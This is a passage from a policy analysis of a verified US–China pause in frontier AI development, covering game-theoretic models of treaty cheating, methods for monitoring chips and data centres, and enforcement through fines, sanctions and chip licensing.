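The delay before a restart depends partly on how the agreement works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that only verify what chips are doing with agreements that build restrictions into the chips. Under the first kind, a country that detects cheating can respond at once. Under the second, a country that cheats may have secretly prepared ways around the restrictions, while its rival still has to work out how to unlock its own chips. By Gan's figures, two months spent unlocking them would shorten the agreement by eight months.

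Negotiators could also try to stop the window from shrinking. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, borrows an idea from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It proposes limiting AI capability and chips so that a party that cheated would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, and tightening the limits if that time fell. It even proposes destroying the weights of some existing models. The figure of two to three years is a guess that includes a margin for error, but the proposal directly addresses the growth in computing power that ends the agreement in Gan's example.

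### Rivals that are nearly equal

The 12-month window depends on the follower doing little research of its own and learning mostly from the leader. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power. That seems low for a country with its own frontier AI companies. The table shows what happens if the follower does more of its own research and relies less on diffusion, starting from the same speed and six-month lag.

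| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's computing power | Window at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50%, with no diffusion | 6.0 | Never |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months even without diffusion. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and the agreement could at least begin.

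If the countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day and the window is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can be sustained. If it takes nine months, an agreement can last until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4. If the cheating country has to complete the full 18 months of progress from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, the agreement can last until month 22.8.

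The main example uses a much looser standard, under which the follower gains the full 3.2 as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. But in the simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches expert-surpassing AI first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead. If the prize goes to whoever reaches expert-surpassing AI first, the follower has no reason to cheat. Gan accepts this and says the example describes a contest in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

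The same assumption therefore makes the problem both easier to solve and less serious. A follower that does little research of its own leaves the leader plenty of time to respond, but is also unlikely to win by cheating. A follower strong enough to win outright would leave the leader much less time. The results for near-equal rivals are probably the better guide to a close contest between the United States and China.

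How long the agreement lasts also depends on two other assumptions. If the leader would win 60 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement, which then lasts only until month 2.9. The leader's chips also multiply during a pause, which could reduce the follower's time to respond to a secret advance. If that time starts at 12 months and shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

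### When a race looks much more dangerous

In the game, a two-sided race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation, which uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, the chance is 80 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month joint pause. One might expect this difference to make an agreement easier to sustain.

With an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather lose to a cheat than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and an agreement is impossible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The window is shrinking in the meantime, and at the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The countries would have to pause for six months before the threat became credible, and nothing in the game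 would stop them from cheating until then.

A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't solve the problem. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race is 28 percent, the threat to restart is credible immediately, but the countries gain less by avoiding a race, so the agreement can be supported only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The agreement requires a race dangerous enough that both countries will accept monitoring to prevent it, but not so dangerous that neither would ever restart one.

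### Numbers that nobody has measured

How long the agreement remains supportable depends heavily on the assumed values of survival and control. With the same price for monitoring, Gan's formulas and catch-up times make it supportable until about month 30 if control is worth 3 instead of 4, and until about month 12 if control is worth 6.

The figure of 27 is also an assumption, and nobody knows what finding rate real monitoring could achieve. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s (an advanced Nvidia AI chip) would be difficult to hide, but nobody can fully rule out a hidden one. It is hard to estimate from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. Monitoring might easily reach a finding rate of 0.03 a month, or it might fall far short.

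### What false alarms change

In Gan's game, every finding is true, but real evidence can mislead. Researchers have studied the consequences of this since the 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first work on inspection games. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe these games as models in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it might gain by violating.

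*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with a game without false alarms. A state that complies gets 0, one that violates the treaty and gets caught loses b, and one that violates it undetected gains d. The state complies if the chance of missing a violation is below b/(b + d). In the running example, b is 1.5 and d is 0.7, so the limit is 68 percent, the same as Gan's.

As in repeated play, false alarms lower the value of complying. With a 10 percent chance that a false alarm ends the agreement and starts a race, mutual restraint is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. The required chance of timely detection rises from 32 to 39 percent, and each country is willing to pay less for monitoring. Together, these changes move the last supportable date from month 18.9 to about month 8.

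A second problem is that the inspector might not act. In Avenhaus's model, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium once false alarms are possible. If the inspector is certain that the other side complies, inspecting can only produce false alarms, so it would rather not inspect, and then the other side would cheat. In Gan's game, the countries pay for monitoring in advance, but the same difficulty appears when they decide whether to restart. If both countries comply, every alarm is false, so a leader that trusts the agreement should ignore alarms, and a follower that expects this can cheat.

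The leader should restart only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the follower is cheating. Restarting gains the leader 0.4 if the follower is cheating, but if the follower is innocent, it turns a joint pause into a race and the leader loses 1.5. Suppose the leader initially puts the chance of cheating at 5 percent, and monitoring detects 32 percent of cheats in time but also flags 5 percent of innocent countries. After an alarm, the chance that the follower is cheating is only 25 percent. That chance would reach 79 percent only if monitoring flagged no more than about 0.45 percent of innocent countries.

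With more reliable monitoring, an inspector may still doubt whether an alarm means a violation. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) discusses American officials who wanted unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance. A more reliable system makes an alarm more credible, but it also makes the other side less likely to have risked cheating. O'Neill concluded that a system can give more ambiguous evidence and still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

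One remedy is for the inspector to commit to a strategy and credibly announce it in advance. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty's book on verification, studies this approach. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector always checks, and announces how readily it will raise an alarm. If it makes the alarm just sensitive enough, the other side complies. An AI agreement would need a similar commitment about restarting, which is harder to make credible because a government can always change its mind after an alarm.

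The other remedy is to investigate alarms before acting on them. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) models a nuclear plant that receives two surprise inspections a year. After a false alarm, the inspector clears up the matter, at some loss to both sides, and the game continues. False alarms still make compliance harder to secure. If each inspection has a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, the operator complies when the loss from being caught is at least 50 percent of the gain from a year of undetected cheating. If a false alarm at each inspection has an expected loss of 10 percent of that gain, this threshold rises to about 63 percent. But the best times to inspect hardly change, and Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms.

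That conclusion depends on having time to investigate. A nuclear inspector can spend weeks resolving a discrepancy without the plant's operator gaining a decisive advantage. In an AI pause, an investigation uses up part of the response window. A two-month investigation would have the same effect as a two-month delay in restarting, and the agreement would last until month 10.9.

### One review at a time

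Gan's game covers the decisions at a single review date. In the game, a country that starts a secret programme cannot stop it and hide the evidence, and nobody can punish it after it has won. The game also leaves out renewal and renegotiation, though Gan suggests that repeated renewals could make agreement easier.

Renewals could also make a secret advance harder to deter if both countries can calculate when the agreement will fail. The payoff of 2.5 assumes that both pause to the end. A government in month 12 that expects the agreement to collapse in month 19 cannot count on 2.5, so it has less reason to comply now. As in any repeated game with a known last round, the agreement might then fail well before month 19.

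A shorter pause avoids part of this problem. In the simulation, the follower needs 12 months to overtake a paused leader, so it could not overtake during a shorter pause even if nobody monitored it. But the leader has to restart on schedule. If it extends the pause without knowing whether the follower has been cheating, the follower may already have closed most of the gap.

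## Can compliance with an AI agreement be checked?

Gan's game measures monitoring in findings per month but doesn't specify what inspectors would look for. They would need to find out how many advanced chips a state has, where the chips are, what they are running, and whether the state has undeclared sites. Most proposals begin with the chips because only a few factories can make them and, unlike code, they can't be copied.

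The United States and China have no inspections of this kind. In mid-November 2026, even their channel for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet operating, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Researchers from both countries have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that these "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

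### Counting and locating chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the party trying to cheat is a state with ample resources. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of trying to detect secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and a cheat might not need a large one because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

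Chip accounting would start with each state declaring its chips and data centres. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Other inspectors would watch the factories and follow new chips to declared sites. If the production records are complete, the difference between the chips made and the chips counted is the most that anyone could be hiding.

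Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates them as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest proposed audits would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and constant monitoring for deception, but the researchers who defined that standard thought it was not yet feasible. Inspectors could do some of the work by remote video, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes as relatively established. The paper also suggests using export controls to try out methods that a later AI agreement could adopt.

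Chips could also report their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay would limit how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This method requires no visits and may reveal only a general location. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

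Inspectors also need to know that the chips leaving a factory are what they appear to be. In *Part III* of their study of hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips with a tamper-resistant processor that reports on their use, and propose thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slips n altered devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 1,000 devices but only about 10 percent for 100. A state would need many altered chips to get around a limit on AI development, but it might need only one to steal a powerful model, and the sample would almost certainly miss a single chip.

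### What the chips are running

A state can keep all its chips where it promised and still use them for a forbidden training run. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification prototypes, gives examples of what a state might have to prove, such as that a group of chips is only running a finished model ("inference") and not training a new one, or that training follows the agreed code and data.

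Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 99 percent of the work, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At that rate, a forbidden run that needed 30 million chip-hours would take about three and a half years.

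To check the register, inspectors can repeat part of the work. They take a saved copy of a model, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and see whether they get the recorded result. They don't have to repeat much of it. If one entry in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,000 entries has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. Finding somewhere to do this is difficult because the records contain the operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but call this "a tall order".

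Newer designs try to avoid relying on that shared trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices called network taps on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can then pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it while protecting its contents. The operator can't substitute innocent data, because its hash wouldn't match.

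Cankaya, in *Research Note*, estimates that taps on these outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's upfront price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Far more data moves between the chips inside a data centre, and Cankaya expects that operators would have to phase in taps there. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines taps with isolated computers that repeat a random sample of the work. It treats zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, as an option once they mature.

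Inspectors could also make forbidden work impractical, so that they need to learn less about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into small groups, for example of 128, and limiting how much data can pass in or out of each. A model that answers questions sends and receives little text, but groups that train a model together have to exchange updates to all of it. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, sending one update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours.

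Limits on the interconnect between AI chips need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found in experiments on AI chips that these limits separate training from inference. MIRI also reports that Amodo has built a prototype that limits each tray of chips in a rack. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limits less effective.

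Measuring electricity would be less intrusive still. Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could reliably identify a chip's work from its power use if a state was trying to fool them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current an Nvidia H200 draws during training, inference and non-AI work, including training episodes hidden in declared inference. These laboratory measurements are a start, but an uncooperative data centre would be a much harder test.

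Estimates of when verification could be ready vary. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development, although they thought inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, made pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years of serious effort. None of these systems has yet operated between rival states.

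### Undeclared sites and the people who know about them

Network taps and cameras only work at sites that inspectors know about. To find other sites, states would rely on their intelligence agencies, which can use satellite images, intercepted communications and spies. Aarne and Petrie expect the agencies to pass what they find to an international body, as they do with nuclear technology. The agencies would know from gaps in the chip records how many chips they had to look for.

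People who work on a secret programme can reveal things that satellites cannot detect. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work well. Both can test claims about models, research practices and chip production. But nobody can predict when an insider will come forward. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

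The chance that an insider exposes the programme therefore depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. In Gan's example, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of a finding within 12 months, and insiders alone would provide that only if about 385 people knew. With 20 people, the chance would be 2 percent. The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and a government could push it lower by screening and watching its staff. A government could also dismiss a defector's story as a fabrication, whereas Gan assumes that both sides accept every finding.

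### The verified pause in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines many of these methods in a scenario called "Plan A". It is a recommendation and not a forecast. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the verification scheme. (The blog's author wrote some of the plan's text and has recommended grants to groups developing the monitoring technology.) The scheme works as follows:

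1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries' auditors check that they do.
2. The governments trace existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and manufacturers' customer records lead to the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them.
3. The chips go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where auditors from the other country install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment would take one to two years to develop.
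4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models at these sites. A shared ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and both countries raise it at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI that is about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They use it to work on making more advanced systems safe, which takes until about 2040.

The pause would thus follow years of monitored development, giving inspectors time to gain experience. But by then both countries would have very capable AI, so a country that cheated would have less development left to do. Checking compliance with the ceiling would also take more than counting chips. Inspectors would have to test models, make sure the tested model was the one in use, and trust that the tests revealed what it could do. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

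Plan A allows for the 1.5 percent of chips that go undetected. The AI Futures Project calculates that if a state used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, the state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, the response window would be about ten times as long as the 12 months in Gan's example, and roughly a tenth of the monitoring would be enough to deter cheating.

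That estimate is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of covert projects a "current best guess" and says that team members had different intuitions. Much depends on algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capability. The hidden chips would be about one sixty-seventh of the total. If better algorithms doubled what each chip could achieve every year, the hidden chips could do as much after about six years as the whole stock could at the start. If the doubling took six months, this would take about three years. A dangerous system might need more than that, but a secret project that kept adopting new algorithms could catch up much faster than its share of chips suggests.

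### Progress that needs few chips

Better algorithms weaken nearly every check that works by counting chips. In the compute-accounting example, the forbidden run needed 30 million chip-hours. If better algorithms halved that requirement each year, the run would need only 7.5 million after two years, and the same unexplained 1 percent of chip time would supply them in about 10 months instead of three and a half years. To keep up, the parties would have to lower the agreement's limits and inspect smaller and smaller sites. Astral Codex Ten predicts that once a university's computers are enough to train dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other will no longer be able to make such a deal.

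An agreement could also try to limit research into better algorithms. That would be harder to check, because experiments can be far smaller than a full training run and can look like permitted work, and because ideas are not physical objects that inspectors can count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem and warns that research on verification could show developers how to evade the limits.

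AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the low-tech approach of sending human auditors into AI companies. Most of these companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of experiments. Auditors who could read the logs and internal messages might find it "largely trivial" to spot forbidden research.

Auditors could probably check compliance by a company that does all its work on systems they can see. They would be less likely to catch a government that sets up a separate, secret team. The auditors would also learn most of the company's technical secrets, which their own government would want.

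### When inspection makes a state less secure

Fear of what inspectors might learn has obstructed arms control for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access. But the same access may reveal military weaknesses, and a rival that learns of them may do better to attack or start an arms race than to keep the agreement.

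An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned. In their model, monitoring can deter cheating when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλM − c

λ is the chance in each period that a secret arms programme succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. M is how much better off a state is if it succeeds than if the other side punishes it, and c is the programme's cost. G is the two states' combined gain from the agreement, which is the most a cheating state could be made to lose.

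For instance, if δ is close to 1, M is 20, G is 4 and c is 0.2, monitoring has to detect at least 39 percent of continuing programmes in each period when λ is 0.1, and at least 94 percent when λ is 0.2. So a technology that a state can develop quickly requires far more intrusive inspections.

Monitoring must also not reveal too much. In the running example, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race. If a state's inspectors learned something that raised its payoff from racing by more than 1.5, that state would do better to break the agreement and use the information. No agreement is possible when even the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating reveals that much.

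Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that a state that detects cheating can respond as well as it could have without an agreement. A country that has paused its AI programme and needs months to restart it is less able to respond, so the result is too optimistic for an AI pause.

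The evidence comes from three periods. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors could have confirmed this with full access. But the office that had hidden the programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the most sensitive visits, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide.

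Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so checking compliance would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material were.

In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides reached a treaty on intermediate-range missiles after American officials designed a narrower check. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving it was banned, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

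These cases are good evidence that the trade-off is real, but they don't show how often it is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure includes spending that safer inspections would not have prevented. Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they decided that their military was hiding its own incompetence, so what a government calls a security risk may partly reflect internal politics.

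AI combines features of both interwar cases. Large data centres are conspicuous and slow to build, as battleships were, but military and civilian work on algorithms overlaps, as it did in aircraft production. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a secretive state whose armed forces run the relevant sites than for one with a free press and civilian operators. By that reasoning, China has more to fear from inspectors than the United States does. But American companies keep their most valuable models and methods in the data centres that inspectors would visit, and a complete list of data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

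### How far privacy-preserving checks help

The sensor at the missile factory is a precedent for hashes, isolated recalculation and zero-knowledge proofs, which are also meant to let an inspector check whether a state kept to the rules while learning as little else as possible. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor for the same reason, but both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets and report violations.

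Rivals could also avoid relying on a single trusted device. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which each side supplies its own security processor and the equipment locks if the processors' outputs differ. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Nesting one side's enclosure inside the other's might make this possible.

These designs could make inspections at declared data centres much less revealing. They do little to help find undeclared ones, because nobody can attach a network tap to a site they don't know about. If American officials suspected that China had put a computing cluster on a military base, they would have to rely on intelligence or inspect the base, which is the kind of visit governments have resisted most.

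### Which violations would come to light

No one has measured how quickly a real inspection system would detect cheating on an AI agreement. The times below are rough judgments based on the methods described above, and assume that inspectors have access and that their equipment is already in place.

| Violation | What could reveal it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Moving many chips out of a declared site | Cameras, recounts and location checks | Days to months |
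| A large training run at a declared site | Network taps, repeated calculations and bandwidth limits | Weeks to months |
| A large undeclared data centre | Gaps in chip records, satellite images and insiders | Probably months, but not certain |
| A programme spread across small undeclared sites | Gaps in chip records and insiders | Years, or never |
| A small team that secretly improves algorithms | Insiders and intercepted communications | Possibly never |

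Once the equipment needed existed, inspectors could probably check compliance with a limit on large training runs within the 12-month window of Gan's main example. If the rivals were closer to equal and the window was only four or five months, inspectors might find a large undeclared data centre too late. A ban on research would be much harder to check, and a government that signed one would have to accept that its rival might break it without getting caught.

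## What would make defection too costly?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification from enforcement in *Against racing to AGI*. Verification shows a state whether its rival is complying, while enforcement changes what the rival gets from defecting. They think enforcing an AI agreement would require very strong measures, possibly even against small violations, because racing ahead could bring such a large advantage. They found few concrete proposals for enforcement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline, drawing on other kinds of dispute.

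### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an outside body fines any state that it catches advancing in secret. Let F be the fine, in the same units as the payoffs, and let p be the chance that the body detects a violation while it can still collect. In the running example, a state that defects alone then expects 3.2 − pF, and a state that defects along with its rival expects 1.0 − pF. Complying still yields 2.5 if the rival complies and 0.6 if it defects. So a state does better to comply with a complying rival when

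pF ≥ T − R = 0.7

and better to comply even with a defecting rival when

pF ≥ P − S = 0.4

Both conditions hold when F is at least 0.7/p, which makes complying the dominant strategy. If the chance of detection is 32 percent, which was just enough in Gan's game, F has to be at least about 2.2.

That is a heavy fine in an example that values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If p is only 10 percent, the fine F has to be 7, which is more than the 5 that survival and full control are worth together, so no penalty could be large enough.

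A smaller fine can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, which is still unsafe. With p at 0.32 and F between 1.25 and 2.2, neither state would join a race that its rival had started, but each would still gain by starting one.

The threat to resume racing leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium, but a large enough fine for defecting removes it. With such a fine, the two states have to trust the body that collects it but not each other.

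A regime could combine a fine with restarting. If the complying state restarts when it detects cheating, the cheater's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, which has the same effect as a fine of 2.2. Restarting also limits the damage to the complying state. For complying to be dominant, the fine must then be at least the larger of 0.7/p − 2.2 and 0.4(1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of detection.

| Chance of timely detection (p) | Fine needed on its own | Fine needed if the rival also restarts |
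|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 32% | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.04 |

At 32 percent, the threat to restart is already enough to deter a state that trusts its rival from defecting, so the fine of 0.85 is needed only for a state that expects its rival to cheat.

Mistaken fines raise the fine needed to deter defection. If the body fines innocent states with probability f, a fine on its own has to be at least 0.7/(p − f). With f at 0.1 and p still at 0.32, the minimum fine rises from 2.2 to about 3.2, and a state that always complies loses about 0.3 on average to mistaken fines.

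No existing body could make the United States or China pay a fine for defecting. Any real penalty would have to come from the two states themselves, from other countries, or from the design of the hardware.

### Sanctions and chip export controls

Sanctions lower the payoff from defecting alone (T). They also lower the payoff from a mutual race (P) if other countries punish both racers. The state that discovers the cheating is the most likely to impose sanctions. It would lose trade, but a government that thinks its rival is about to overtake it would probably accept that. Its allies would lose trade too, and those that felt less threatened might not join in.

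A bigger problem is how little time sanctions have to work. Suppose a state discovers its rival's secret advance halfway through the 12-month response window in Gan's main example. Sanctions then have six months to hurt the rival before it is too strong to care. To total 2.2, they would have to reduce its payoff by about 0.37 a month, over a third of the value of survival in the example. If the state that discovered the cheating also restarts its own development, a total of 0.85 is enough, or about 0.14 a month. But a cheat that expects to win may count on other countries lifting the sanctions once it has won.

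Cutting off the supply of chips would also slow the secret programme directly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. But a cut-off wouldn't affect chips the cheat has already installed, and a state that plans to cheat can stockpile chips first.

Export controls are also weak as a penalty because the United States already uses them. A control deters cheating only if it depends on whether the target cheats. China faces limits on advanced chips even without an agreement to restrain AI development, so threatening to impose those limits would do little to deter it. The United States could make the threat meaningful again by relaxing the controls for as long as China complied.

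### Benefits that stop on a violation

Relaxed controls would be a benefit that a state could lose by cheating. Suppose each state receives a benefit worth B and loses it if inspectors catch it cheating, which happens with probability p. The expected loss from cheating is then pB, so B must be at least 0.7/p, the same as the minimum fine. This deters cheating as much as the fine would, but makes the agreement more attractive. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state under a fine, and a benefit of 2.2 raises that to 4.7. A state that would refuse an agreement backed only by penalties might accept this one.

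The drawback of rewarding compliance is that someone has to provide the benefit for as long as both states comply, whereas nobody has to pay a fine that deters defection. If the two states paid each other, the payments would cancel out. Each would have to give something that was worth more to the other than it cost to provide, as in trade.

Withholding a benefit is easier than imposing a punishment because it requires no force or international court, and it usually saves the provider money. But companies that profit from the arrangement may press their government to overlook a violation. Officials may do the same if the government takes a share of the revenue, as the United States does with the 25 percent fee on H200 sales to China.

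The benefit also has to be something the provider can take back. A company can stop serving its models to users in another country, but neither side can withdraw safety research that both have already read. Chips are a poor choice because a country can keep using those it has received, and the extra computing power would help it catch up faster if it cheated.

Side payments can also bring in a state that expects to win. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trailing state could offer concessions to a leader that would refuse an equal agreement. In their model, an equal agreement is worth 1, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning safely is worth 1.5, a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, so it would refuse an equal agreement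 but accept one with an added concession worth slightly more than 0.08. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 percent, racing would be worth 0.96 and the leader would join without a concession.

A concession that the leader receives on signing does nothing to stop it from cheating afterwards. To deter cheating, the trailing state would have to spread its concessions over the life of the agreement and stop them if the leader violated it.

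### Joint control of computing power

A regime could try to make a secret advance impossible, rather than punish it, by ensuring that no state can run advanced chips alone. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that work only with an operating licence, which a government signs cryptographically for each device. If several governments shared the power to sign licences, they could stop a violator's chips by declining to renew them. They could also refuse licences for chips that a state claimed to have lost, so that the state would gain nothing by hiding them.

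The other governments lose little by declining to sign, so the threat is easy to believe. It is hard to decide how many signatures a chip should need. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which a licence from any one of a group of major states would be enough. No state could then lose its chips unless the whole group agreed, which would prevent abuse. But a major state that wanted to cheat could license its own chips.

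If both the United States and China had to sign each licence, neither could license its own violation, but each could shut down the other's chips. A state that had hidden some unlicensed chips could use this safeguard to defect, by refusing to renew its rival's licences and then advancing alone. In the running example, it would get 3.2 and its rival 0.6.

Adding a third signatory and requiring two signatures would solve this only if the third signatory were independent. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in votes to extend a chip's existing rules, since two of three members could refuse to sign until the third met their demands. They note that some people might welcome this leverage if members used it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

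One proposal is to let chips without a current approval fall back to a restricted mode that allows ordinary work but not frontier research. A refusal to sign would then do less damage to a country's economy. But the fallback would be hard to build, and major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

A neutral country could hold the keys or host the chips, but both rivals would have to believe that it would resist pressure from either side. Keeping the chips at home under international guard would offer less protection, because a government can seize machines on its own territory. If the chips needed a foreign signature to keep running, the government's engineers would have to defeat that lock after seizing them, which would give the other side some time to respond.

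### Limits built into the chips

Chips could also enforce the agreement without anyone deciding case by case. They might block a training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks, and accept new rules only when all or most members had signed them. A state could not leave such an agreement quickly, because building new chips without the limits would take time and give the others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

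A chip cannot always tell which work is dangerous, because the harm may depend on what people do with the results. But even limits that identified every forbidden computation could make the agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie explain why with the same model. Let U be the value of winning safely, where the agreement is worth 1. Let d be the chance of catastrophe in a race, and w the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. Defecting is worth U(1 − d)w, so the agreement is stable when

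U(1 − d)w < 1

If the value of winning, U, is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe, d, is 0.1, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning, w, is above 0.74, or odds of about three to one. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, or odds of about five to four. If d is high enough, a state would not cheat even if it was certain to win. The paper puts that point at 1/U, which appears to be a slip, because the inequality gives 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, a state certain to win would therefore stop gaining from cheating when the risk of catastrophe is above 33 percent, rather than the 67 percent that 1/U gives.

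In the model, losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make defection more tempting. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the limit on w in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

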